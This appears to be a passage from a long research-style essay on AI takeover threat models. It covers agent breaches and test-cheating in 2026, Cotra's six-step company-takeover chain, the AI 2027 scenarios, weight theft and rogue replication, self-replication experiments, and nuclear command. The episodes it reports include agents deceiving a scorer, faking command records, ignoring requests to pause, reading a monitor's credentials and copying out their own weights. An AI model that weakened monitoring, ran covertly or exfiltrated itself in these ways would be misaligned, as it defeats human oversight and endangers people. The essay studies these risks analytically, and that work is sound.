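In one of the Indian cases, agents working with data from an American company ended up in the systems of an IT firm near Delhi that did back-office work for that company, though nobody had directed them there. CERT-In also observed agents finding and using the same exposed credential in separate operations. Copies of a model tend to find the same openings, so an organization that one agent has entered by accident should probably expect others to get in too.

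People also deliberately directed AI agents at targets. The widest such campaign, which the security company GreyNoise documented in September, exploited flaws in a popular program for managing printers. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* reports that the campaign hit at least 440 installations at 395 organizations in 48 countries. The attacker gained administrator control of one American high school's network within seven minutes, but at most of the victims GreyNoise identified, the attacker never gained that level of control.

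This is a real example of a common cause. Because 395 organizations had installed the same faulty software, the attacker didn't have to defeat 395 separate defenses. However, a common cause may provide only initial access. The shared flaw let the attacker into every organization, but what was inside differed from one to the next, and going further took more work at each.

Less is public about several other cases:

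- In September, Townsend (2026), in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*, described an investigation into an agent that allegedly logged in to a system, found a flaw and used it to reach personal data.
- In October, Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, reported that agents had got into the company's business systems by way of third-party software.
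- In December, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reported that the AI search company Perplexity had blocked an agent looking for cloud credentials, while related attacks obtained such credentials at two other companies.

An AI developer is an obvious target on the way to a takeover, so the Anthropic case sounds the most alarming. But access to business systems would help a takeover mainly if it led to the computers that hold or run the models.

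AI agents probably reached more organizations in 2026 than have been publicly reported, perhaps many more. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes the security company Manifold's list of 59 incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators hadn't intended. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, and fewer than a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the cause. In India the victims found out only because the AI companies told them.

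### One target as a chain of steps

A count of breached organizations doesn't show how much work each breach takes. AISI's simulated attack on a company network takes 32 steps. AI agents completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and in 6 of 10 in a later test.

Suppose the 32 steps are independent and equally difficult. If an agent passes each one with probability $s$, it finishes with probability $s^{32}$. A 30% chance of finishing requires a success rate of about 96.3% per step, and a 60% chance requires about 98.4%, so an improvement of about two percentage points per step doubles the chance of finishing. At 99.7% per step, the chance of finishing would be about 90%.

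Even a modest gain in reliability against each target raises an AI's chance of success by a larger factor if it needs several targets than if it needs one. With a 30% chance at each of three independent networks, an AI captures all three about 3% of the time. With a 60% chance at each, it does so about 22% of the time, or eight times as often. An AI that needs only one network would succeed twice as often, though its overall chance would still be higher.

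These figures shouldn't carry too much weight. With only ten attempts, chance alone would produce a gain at least this big nearly one time in five, even if agents had not improved between the two tests. The steps surely also differ in difficulty. An agent that found 31 steps trivial and had a 30% chance at the other one would finish just as often, and a single new skill could then explain the whole improvement. The calculation also leaves out a defender who notices a failed step and responds.

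The Hugging Face attack suggests that many agents can also get through a long chain of steps by sharing their solutions. Suppose 100 agents face the same 32 steps, and each has an independent 5% chance of working out any given step. Alone, an agent has practically no chance of finishing. But if the agents post every solution for the others to copy, only one of them has to solve each step. The chance that at least one agent solves a given step is 99.4%, so the group has about an 83% chance of getting through all 32.

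Something like this happened in July. One agent found the credentials, others reproduced its way of extracting data, and another ran commands on the servers. Some agents with little budget left ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances on the test, because the results might help the rest. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. But the advantage was likely smaller than in my idealized example, because copies of one model will often fail at the same steps. Agents also overwrote one another's work, ignored requests to pause and, in one case, allowed about 40 seconds for objections before taking a risky step.

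### Whether footholds amount to power

The agents lost nearly everything within days, which suggests that breaching many systems does not by itself give agents power. A stolen credential worked only until its owner replaced it, and the agents ran only as long as OpenAI's computers ran them. Their numbers also made them easier to notice. The July 4 crash happened because so many agents were using the package store at once, and it started an investigation. The printer campaign was similar in that it made a very large number of breaches but gained deep control at only a minority of its victims.

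But the agents weren't trying to gain lasting control, so we can't conclude much from their failure to get it. Suppose we start with a 50% estimate that agents like these could hold on to what they captured if they tried. If they had tried, and capable agents would still fail 30% of the time, their failure should lower our estimate to about 23%. If they never tried, we would expect to see no lasting control whether or not they were capable of it, so our estimate should stay at about 50%.

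The agents' reasoning suggests that they weren't seeking power. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and judged this to be the main motive of about 60. It judged that roughly 30 were mainly after solutions or records of earlier attempts. OpenAI's summary emphasizes the second motive more, but both were ways of cheating on a test.

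The same analysis found that 66 of the 100 also had a broader interest in obtaining credentials or infrastructure that the group could share. OpenAI similarly describes agents that stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access for the group. So these agents sought a kind of power as a means to an end, but they had no reason to keep it once the test was over.

The agents also held back from some of the harm they could have done. One had a key that would have let it delete or reboot Hugging Face's machines, but decided that using it would pose serious ethical risks. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. At least 96 transcripts contain faked records of commands, but those that Wijk and colleagues found were small trials of a method for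 deceiving the scorer. The agents often tried to evade automated security checks but only rarely showed interest in hiding from people. An AI that wanted lasting control would have to worry much more about people detecting it. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether these agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

The breaches therefore show that agents could get into many systems, whatever their motives, but the loss of those systems shows much less about what they could have kept. The first reading is still right that the agents depended on computers someone else could switch off. A power-seeking AI would have the same weakness until it controlled enough computers of its own, so the research cluster matters more than the 41 servers at Hugging Face. Cotra's forecast of a company takeover and METR's assessment of rogue deployments, in which agents run without their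 developer's knowledge or permission, both concern an AI that gains this control inside its developer. In July, agents with no plan to do so became administrators of one of OpenAI's clusters and read the credentials for a tool that was supposed to catch them.

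## Taking over one AI company first

An AI that gained control of its own developer would have the company's computing power, influence over how its next models are trained, and customers who choose to install those models in their own systems. This makes an AI company the strongest candidate for a single decisive target, because the AI would have to capture only one organization and customers would then spread the compromised models for it.

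Cotra made this case in August 2026, in a personal post she published the same week as her report with Wijk and Greenblatt.

### From a foothold to hard power

Cotra's route starts with a breach inside the company. Six things then have to happen:

1. The agents establish a covert deployment, and it persists.
2. They weaken the security and monitoring systems that might find them.
3. They draw newer and more capable models into the group, and try to make sure that those models share its interests.
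4. The company delegates more and more of its work to these models, until the group controls the company's operations and the development of future AI.
5. Governments and militaries come to depend on the same systems.
6. The agents use this dependence to seize hard power, such as control of armed forces.

The company keeps paying for computers and training better models, unaware that each improvement also strengthens the hidden group.

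Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating on tests that researchers knew of six months earlier, the July attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This was not an estimate of the probability of takeover. In the typical earlier case, a single agent edited a test or looked at an answer file. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together for days on much more ambitious ways of cheating. Cotra thinks that another jump this large in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could motivate agents to try very hard to keep a hidden deployment going.

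Cotra's comparison is mostly about what agents are inclined to do and how well they work together. If we count steps in the chain instead, the agents in July got well short of halfway, because there is no public evidence that they kept a deployment running or influenced a later model. She thinks they could easily have hidden better and planned for the long term if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of an automated scorer.

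Readers asked Cotra how a takeover would happen. One listed seven possibilities, including advanced nanotechnology, a sudden coup by robots, and people simply giving AIs everything they need, and thought most would not be available within six months. Cotra added a fuller explanation on August 30. Her six-month forecast covers only the first step toward takeover. She expects that by then the most advanced agents will probably be capable of establishing a rogue deployment, but she gives no date for the later steps.

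The last link is still the least specific, because an army might depend on an AI to run its drones or only to manage its payroll. Losing the payroll system would be a serious problem, but it wouldn't give the AI any weapons.

### The same route in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, describes a similar route in much more detail. A fictional American company called OpenBrain leads the race to build advanced AI. In September 2027 it has a model called Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and has goals that the company didn't intend. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed and lets the model handle the company's cybersecurity. Agent-4 has no reason to escape, because it will get to design its own successor if the company keeps trusting it.

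Researchers find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them, and a whistleblower leaks their memo. A committee of company leaders and government representatives then must decide whether to keep using the model. In the "race" ending, it votes 6–4 to continue, with a Chinese competitor only two months behind. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

By December, members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders can consult Agent-5, and almost everyone with access uses it for hours every day. Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it waits. In 2028 OpenBrain releases it to the public, and the US military adopts it more widely because it promises weapons to match China's. The leading Chinese AI is also misaligned, and the two AIs agree to support each other against humans. In 2030 the AIs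 kill almost everyone.

The delay until 2030 points to a condition missing from Cotra's short account. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that a misaligned AI could move against humans once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them. Controlling a software company would not be enough, because the AI would also need power stations, chip factories and robots. In the scenario, people help to build these because they expect to benefit.

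| Link | Cotra | *AI 2027*, race ending |
|---|---|---|
| Foothold | Agents run inside the company without its knowledge | The company runs Agent-4 officially but misjudges its goals |
| Monitoring | Agents compromise the systems meant to find them | The AIs subvert the monitoring completely by mid-2028 |
| Successors | Agents draw in newer models | Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve it |
| Delegation | The company hands over its work | Agent-5 gains nearly complete autonomy at OpenBrain |
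| Dependence | Governments and militaries may depend fully on the AIs | Officials, the public and the military all use Agent-5 |
| Hard power | Agents seize it | The AIs build up robots and weapons, then kill almost everyone |

The accounts differ only in how the AI gains its foothold. In Cotra's version, the agents must hide that they are running at all, because anyone who discovers them has an obvious reason to shut them down. Agent-4 only has to hide its goals. People at the company may find suspicious behavior and still disagree about what it means, as they do before the 6–4 vote. An AI in Agent-4's position doesn't need a breach because the company has already put it where it needs to be.

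Neither account depends on an AI that can talk anyone into anything. *AI 2027* says its story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because many important people already want to believe that Agent-5 is safe and useful.

### How likely the whole chain is

If each of Cotra's six conditions independently had a 70% chance of being met, all six would be met about 12% of the time (0.7^6). The overall chance would be lower still, because the initial breach could also fail. So capturing one company can be enough to start a route to takeover that only occasionally succeeds.

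But the conditions are correlated, and treating them as independent is the mistake behind the multiple-stage fallacy. Agents that can hide from a company's security team can probably also influence its next model. A company that misses one warning is more likely to miss another, and a model that impresses its developer will probably impress governments too.

Suppose the company and its customers are either all careless or all careful, with equal probability. If they are careless, each condition has a 95% chance of being met, and if they are careful, each has a 45% chance. Each condition still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance that all six are met is now about 37%, roughly three times the earlier figure. Almost all of that 37% comes from the careless case.

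Dependence on the AI can also work against it. As the company delegates more work to its models and more governments use them, more people could notice that something is wrong. One discovery could block several steps in a takeover at once, because a government that learned of a rogue deployment would be unlikely to put the same developer's models into its weapons.

If the company had a 5% chance of finding and removing the agents each month, they would survive for two years only about 29% of the time. If the agents cut that chance to 1% a month after the first six months, they would survive about 61% of the time. Weakening the monitoring helps the agents mainly because the later steps are so slow. Governments take years to rebuild their work around a new system, so a deployment that lasted a few weeks would end long before they finished.

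The best evidence on the first link is an outside assessment from before the July attack. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but would probably not sustain one against countermeasures. The assessment ended on March 16, so it doesn't cover the companies' later models. If METR's conclusion still held, most attempts would end at the first of the six conditions.

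Some people suspect that agents have already got further. The Peak's *The tech world is getting nervous about AI safety* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote that the public evidence is "totally consistent" with agents having set up persistent rogue deployments inside OpenAI at some point after July 12. It is also consistent with there being none, because a successful covert deployment would leave little public evidence. Patel's point is a good reason for OpenAI to let outsiders look for rogue deployments, though not much of a reason to believe that they would find any.

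### Rival developers

A captured company would still have competitors. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a Capabilities Index. The lead on this index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. If agents captured the leading developer, a rival might soon have a better model, which people could use to look for the agents or defend against them.

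How much this protects anyone depends on the step in the chain. A government is unlikely to switch suppliers whenever another company takes the lead for a few weeks, so a captured developer could stay in second place and still have many customers who depend on it. Rivals matter more at the end of the chain, when the agents try to seize hard power, because other companies' AIs could help stop them.

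The usual reply is that automated research could widen a lead. *AI 2027* begins with rivals three to nine months behind OpenBrain, already a bigger gap than the index suggests. By August 2027, OpenBrain's AIs speed up its algorithmic research 25-fold, compared with 10-fold for its Chinese competitor, which is two months behind. By November, the gap has grown to three months.

A lead can also matter more without getting longer. Suppose two companies follow the same path seven weeks apart. If AI then makes algorithmic research ten times faster at both, the leader is ahead by what would once have been 70 weeks of that research. *AI 2027* attributes about half of normal AI progress to algorithms and half to additional computing power, which AIs don't speed up at first, so total progress would be only about five times faster. The lead would then be worth about 35 weeks of ordinary progress. The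 index's past record therefore doesn't show whether seven weeks is a safe margin, because that depends on how fast the companies are progressing at the time.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario from Kokotajlo's organization, explores what closer rivals would change. OpenBrain now has two American competitors, each only one month behind. One of them builds Elara-3, a mostly aligned AI, and the US government has it and Agent-4 test each other. The results are ambiguous but worrying enough that the president orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. The government later sells most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elara-3's developer.

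This defeats the attempt to take over through one company, but Agent-4 has already reached China's leading developer, where another misaligned AI cooperates with it. More than a dozen governments later choose to run Agent-4 themselves. Even then, the two AIs put their chance of takeover at only 10%. They settle for a deal that gives them three-quarters of the universe beyond Earth and leaves the rest to the United States and its allies.

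With this rivalry, misaligned AIs need to control much more to take over. In the original race ending, the AIs at one American company and its Chinese counterpart were enough. In this scenario, two misaligned AIs have a strong position in China and a presence in more than a dozen other countries, and they still expect to lose a war. This is one author's judgement, and he says he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. Kokotajlo found the sequence of events a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he takes it seriously because similar things often happen in the group's role-playing exercises.

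More developers also means more places where a takeover could start. If each of four companies had an independent 10% chance of having a lasting rogue deployment, the chance that at least one did would be about 34%. The scenario's author regards the overall effect of having more kinds of AI as uncertain, because it raises both the chance that someone builds an aligned AI and the chance that someone builds a misaligned one. He also expects competition to push companies to spend less on safety, but to release powerful models earlier, which might alert the public and the government while there was still time to respond.

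### Whether the rest of the world could defend itself

In a July 2025 essay, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, questioned the last step of the chain. Setting aside *AI 2027*'s timeline for superhuman AI, he objected that the leading AI in the scenario gains enormous power while everyone else's defenses stay about the same, even though people in it cure cancer and aging by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, he argued, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with air filters and sensors.

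Buterin thinks several kinds of defense could improve quickly. Cleaner air, rapid testing and stronger immune systems might together cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 10 to 20. AI could help programmers find flaws in critical software before they release it. People could also use their own AI to check claims from a more persuasive one, and this might be useful even if their own AI was slightly less intelligent.

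These defenses wouldn't have to work perfectly, because an AI that already had a comfortable position might not risk an attack that had a good chance of partly failing. But Buterin lists three conditions for the defenses to succeed. Local authorities must run physical security with systems that the leading AI doesn't control. The leading AI must be unable to disable everyone's defenses at once by hacking. It also must not control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare.

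Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that a rival company with a friendly AI could foil any particular plan of attack, including a biological one, and that real events would probably be messier than the scenario's quick, clean victory. But he expects that by then power will be too concentrated for such a rival to exist. The leading companies will have bought, merged with or outcompeted the others, and the AIs developing new defenses will be the same ones planning the takeover. Those AIs could fund plenty of impressive safety projects and neglect only the ones that would stop them.

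Kokotajlo also thinks a friendly AI six months behind would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the front, as they recently have by a comfortable margin on Epoch's index. But at least one of those companies would also need an aligned AI, and he expects the extra work of aligning one to set a company back by more than three months, which would leave it too far behind to help.

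Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies AI and the concentration of power, replied that six months might not matter much. If an AI needs years to build the factories and robots for a takeover, a defender who starts six months later still has time to respond. He and Kokotajlo seem to have different uses of the lead in mind. Six months is a small part of years of construction, but it could be decisive if the leading AI used it to find a strategy its opponents hadn't thought of, or to sabotage their defenses.

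Davidson also suggested a way to catch an AI that was holding back. The company's employees could ask both the AI and human experts for the 50 most promising defenses, and be suspicious if the AI missed a great idea. Kokotajlo doubted that this would produce enough agreement for anyone to act. He pointed out that outside experts could already list ways OpenAI might limit its own power, and that nobody treats the company's failure to adopt them as proof of bad intentions.

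Better defenses might also protect a country without stopping a takeover. Kokotajlo gives the example of France, which could make its electricity grid impossible to hack and still lose to an army of robots built in the United States and China. Buterin's defenses would help most against a sudden collapse. To keep control of its future, a country would also need enough military strength or allies to resist an AI backed by the two largest economies.

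The disagreement then depends on whether different companies' AIs would oppose each other. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, argued that if there were several superintelligences, all misaligned, they would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Davidson thought some might do better by siding with people, since any one of them could expose the others, and human legal institutions could make a promised reward more credible. Finnveden supports offering such deals, but he thinks that even if a large enough offer would prevent a takeover, there is a less than 50% chance that people would make it.

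Finnveden also thought it plausible that a government would want several companies to supply the AI for its armed forces. Capturing one developer would then give an AI control of only some of the military's systems. To control the rest, it would have to capture the other suppliers or reach an agreement with their AIs, which would be an obstacle unless the suppliers' models shared the same flaws.

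## Stolen model weights and copies running outside the developer

A trained AI model is stored as a large set of numbers called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. If a misaligned AI copied its weights to computers outside its developer's control, the developer could no longer be sure of switching it off. The weights are therefore a natural candidate for a single decisive target, because a theft from one company can't be undone.

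Someone who steals a model's weights gains only the ability to run copies of it. The AI would still need computers to run on, money to pay for them, and a way to avoid being shut down. The stolen model would also be no more capable than when it was stolen, while developers went on training better ones.

### Several hundred million copies

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued that AIs could defeat all of humanity combined even if none of them was smarter than a capable human. He asked only who would win if AIs around the world coordinated against us, not why they might do so. His main reason for thinking the AIs could win was how many of them there could be.

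Training a model takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky assumed that the first AI able to do everything a remote worker can do would take about $10^{30}$ operations to train and $10^{14}$ operations per second to run. The computers used for training could then run the model for

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16} \text{ seconds, or about 300 million years.}$$

That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each, over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers.

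These figures assumed that such an AI would arrive around 2036, and the number of copies depends heavily on the size of the training run. If $10^{27}$ operations were enough to train it and each copy still needed the same computing power to run, there would be about 300,000 copies, which is also the number of Agent-4 copies the company runs in *AI 2027*. Recent models also work through problems step by step before they answer, which takes more computing per task than answering at once.

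The calculation also assumes the developer's computers, which a thief wouldn't have. With a thousandth of the developer's computing power, a thief could run 300,000 copies in Karnofsky's case and 300 in the smaller one. One reader objected that even the developer might have spent its whole budget on training. Karnofsky replied that a company that had just proved its technology could probably raise as much money again. A thief would find it much harder to raise money openly with a stolen model.

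### The need for an "AI headquarters"

Karnofsky recognized that even a huge population of AIs could be easy to destroy, because most of the servers would be concentrated in a few places that people could attack or shut down once they realized what was happening. The AIs would therefore need at least one "AI headquarters", a property under their control where they could safely run servers, do research and build equipment. Human allies might provide one, or a government might agree to protect it. AIs might also secretly use their developer's servers as a headquarters, in which case they wouldn't need to steal anything.

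The AIs at the headquarters would then earn money, buy property and computing power, and build factories and weapons, until governments hesitated to attack it, as they do with many small countries today. Its purpose might stay ambiguous for much of this time. Eventually AIs elsewhere would join in. People could shut those AIs down but would lose the work they did, which would leave the headquarters with a larger share of the world's resources.

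Karnofsky's AIs need only one headquarters to begin with, but most of the ways he suggests they could win from there require action on a large scale. They might build overwhelming amounts of military equipment, or hack enough computer systems worldwide to disable most other people's equipment. A third option, extremely powerful weapons, might require fewer targets. The scale is large mainly because he assumes that AIs already work throughout the economy and take the same side. Without that assumption, the headquarters is more like a small hostile state with an unusually skilled workforce.

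An AI running outside the developer would also have to survive long enough to grow. Karnofsky compared the situation to a civil war, in which people can quickly go from peace to fighting once they see a chance of winning. A reader pointed out that civil wars divide people with competing interests, whereas almost everyone would lose from an AI takeover and so have reason to unite against it. The reader didn't think this was a strong objection, given humanity's poor record on global problems.

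Karnofsky also considered a world where people deliberately run very few advanced AIs. A single escaped AI could be especially dangerous there, because it would find plenty of computing power and little competition for it. In 2026, by contrast, competition is intense. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for AI model output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. An escaped AI would have to outbid other customers for computing power, or take it from owners who would probably notice the loss.

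### METR's model of rogue replication

In July 2023, METR proposed a threat model called "autonomous replication and adaptation", in which the AIs have no central headquarters. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) explains that it concerned whether AI agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new problems. The threat model didn't require an AI to steal its own weights.

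In 2024 METR followed this with a "rogue replication" threat model, in which AI agents outside human control earn money, use it to acquire computing power, and spread across many separate clusters of computers. METR looked for a decisive barrier that would stop such a population from growing large and didn't find one.

Once an AI's weights have been stolen and copies are running elsewhere, defenders can no longer stop it by shutting it down at one company. They have to find every copy. Suppose the AI runs in 50 clusters and the authorities have an independent 90% chance of finding each one. They would find all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. But the clusters might share a weakness, such as a common source of money. If there were a 50% chance that finding one cluster exposed them all, the AI's chance of keeping at least one would fall from over 99% to about 50%.

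On average, five of the 50 independent clusters would survive. That might be enough for the AI to start again, but it would be a poor base for fighting a government. METR gave rogue replication a lower priority than other threats, and one good reason to do so is that an AI could survive without being able to take over. In an online debate about whether rogue replicating agents could be stopped, one participant who thought they would be hard to eliminate still expected the world to deny them most of the supply of advanced chips, and did not claim that the skills needed to replicate would be enough for a takeover.

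AI companies have also lowered the priority of replication as a warning sign. Anthropic originally treated it as a capability that would require stronger safeguards, but downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so a model's ability to replicate no longer delays its release. These changes don't show that agents are bad at replicating.

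### Tests of self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. The institute tests them on separate parts of replication, such as buying computing power or installing a model on a new machine. On 11 of these tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

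The models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to copy themselves onto the new computers and to keep their access. The tests are simplified, and a real agent would have to complete the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. The UK AI Security Institute therefore treats failing these tests as evidence that a model can't replicate, but doesn't treat passing them all as proof that it can. It judged the models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

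Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research tested much more of the sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model onto it and get the copy running. The Claude and GPT agents couldn't copy their own weights, which their developers keep private, so they copied the downloadable model Qwen3.5-122B. Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller downloadable model, copied itself.

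| Agent | Released | Success, excluding refusals | Success, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | not given | 33% | 27% |

The column that excludes refusals better indicates what a misaligned AI could do, because an AI trying to replicate wouldn't refuse. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself to three new machines in sequence, with each copy attacking the next machine. The chain spanned three continents and took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

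However, the researchers had built each target with a single simple flaw and no other defenses, told the agent where to find it, and supplied the expensive chips that a copy needs. On the open internet, an agent would have to find such machines itself. Air and colleagues think this is probably the main bottleneck, since few internet-connected servers have suitable chips.

A population grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before someone shuts it down. If a copy makes $k$ attempts and each succeeds with probability $q$, it makes $kq$ new copies on average. An agent with a 33% success rate needs more than three attempts, and an agent with a 6% rate needs about 17. Each successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so time would be only a small obstacle if suitable machines were plentiful. If only one machine in a hundred that the agent tried was as badly defended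 as Palisade's, the agent with the 33% rate would need about 300 attempts.

*Signals in the Noise* (2026), published a month after Palisade's experiment, states that current agents cannot yet replicate fully autonomously with publicly available techniques, but it bases this on the UK AI Security Institute's work from 2025. Palisade's results show that the claim no longer holds for easy targets, but not whether agents could replicate against ordinary defenses.

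The UK institute had seen no model try this spontaneously, but in controlled experiments models have sometimes tried when researchers gave them a reason. For example, researchers fine-tuned Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. According to Air and colleagues, it then took an opportunity to copy out its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

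### The story of Sable

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, includes a detailed story in which stealing model weights leads to human extinction. In the story, a superhuman AI called Sable finishes training in the near future and can already solve the most famous open problem in mathematics. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) lists what Sable does next. The table shows how many targets each step seems to need.

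| Step | What Sable must capture or achieve | Few targets or wide success? |
|---|---|---|
| Gets past its safety guardrails | Controls at one developer | One target |
| Steals its own weights | The same developer's security | One target |
| Runs an unmonitored copy | Enough computing power in one place | One target, if nobody finds it |
| Gains access to biological laboratories | At least one suitable laboratory | Perhaps one target |
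| Starts a pandemic | One release, followed by failure to contain it | Wide success |
| Becomes a true superintelligence | A technical advance | No further target, given enough computing power |
| Invents microscopic self-replicating factories | Another technical advance | No further target, given a laboratory |
| Covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels | A world unable to resist | Wide success |
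| Launches space probes | Control of the necessary industry | Follows from the previous step |

Sable captures very few targets individually. The pathogen and the factories both copy themselves, so a few successes can affect the whole world. The story is therefore close to the single-breach picture, but only because Sable also makes two enormous technical advances. Without the factories, it would need another way to replace the human industry that its computers depend on.

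The scenario also requires the rest of the world to fail in many ways at once. Sable's developer does no real safety testing, and hundreds of companies adopt the model uncritically. When intelligence agencies detect Sable's cyberattacks, they blame human hackers. The plague lasts for years without anyone suspecting an AI.

Kraus objects that every obstacle Sable gets past is also an opportunity to stop it. Researchers could take warning signs more seriously, AI companies could protect their weights better, and laboratories could tighten their own security. Cheap AI models could watch more capable ones for signs of scheming. He also doubts that a moderately superhuman AI could easily invent the factories, and he notes that by the time a true superintelligence existed, there might be billions of other capable AI agents in its way.

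Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to keep those other agents on our side, so the agents might collude with each other and leave us out. They also expect a superintelligence to need few experiments, because it could learn a lot from existing data and simulations. If they are right about both, most of Kraus's obstacles would do little more than delay Sable. Kraus thinks aligning AIs might be easier than they believe, and that even imperfect alignment could prevent widespread collusion.

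Kraus is most convincing about the world's failure to notice. After the breaches of 2026, it is hard to believe that nobody would suspect an AI, since governments and companies have already traced several attacks to AI agents. But suspicion may not be enough to identify the source. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was responsible was a key need because the international response depended on it.

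### Stealing the leading model or an older one

Anyone can already download open-weight models for free, and the best of these are not far behind the best closed models. A thief who stole a model no better than these would gain little. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on Epoch's Capabilities Index was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

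The gap may be wider for the skills an escaped AI would need. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests, and suggests that the true gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. If that applied to the four-month figure, the gap would be nearly eight months.

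Someone who stole the leading model would therefore have an advantage of perhaps four to eight months over people who could only download one. The advantage over other developers would be shorter, since the median lead on Epoch's index has lasted about seven weeks. If the AI needed several years to build a headquarters with its own factories, its opponents would have much better models by the time it finished, unless it could improve itself as quickly as they improved theirs.

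If possessing the weights of an early-2026 model were enough for takeover, anyone who downloaded an equivalent model a few months later would have been in the same position. Many people can run such models, and nobody has taken over the world with one, which is some evidence that the weights of existing models aren't enough. This is weak evidence about more capable models. It is also little evidence about models that would seek power if they had the chance, because most users don't ask models to seek power and most models may not be inclined to.

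An equally capable open-weight model might not be a good substitute for a misaligned AI's own weights. An AI that wants a particular future needs copies or successors with the same goal, and the other model could have different goals. The AI could still use a downloaded model as a worker, much as Claude Opus 4.6 installed Qwen in Palisade's experiment, but it would have the same difficulty trusting that model as people have trusting AI.

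A gap of a few months, like a lead between rival developers, would matter more if automated research sped up progress. The stolen model would also become outdated sooner, but it could do a great deal of harm first, especially if it could design decisive weapons within weeks.

Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* similarly argues that starting a rogue deployment seems fundamentally easy, while causing a catastrophe requires either a few wildly superhuman actions or many less extraordinary ones. Sable takes the first route, but the agents in METR's model would have to take many actions, each of which would give people another chance to find them.

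Stealing the weights of a model like those of 2026 would be only one step toward takeover. One company could no longer shut the AI down, and the AI would have more time and more attempts. It would still have to obtain weapons or persuade people to hand over control, while relying on chips and electricity from an economy run by its opponents. A much more capable model might need only its weights and a modest number of computers, so the theft could be the last step people had a real chance of preventing.

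## Nuclear command, military systems and mass-casualty weapons

People who say that one breach could be enough for an AI takeover are often thinking of nuclear command. Nuclear command consists of the people, procedures and equipment through which a state's leaders order a nuclear attack. An AI that could trigger such an attack would have a major strategic advantage, though not necessarily a decisive one.

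### One command system, many barriers

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. In China, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), that authority belongs solely to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the general secretary of the Communist Party. Neither leader can launch a missile personally, because other people have to confirm that the order is genuine and carry it out. Two-person rules stop anyone from completing a critical step alone, and physical locks keep many weapons from arming until the crew enters a code.

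These safeguards all protect a single target, and an AI that got past all of them would control one country's command system. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, each with its own codes, equipment and staff, so success in one would probably help only a little in the others.

How many targets the AI needs also depends on what it wants from the weapons.

| What the AI wants | What it has to defeat | Targets |
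|---|---|---|
| A launch that no leader ordered | Every safeguard on at least one weapon | One, behind many steps |
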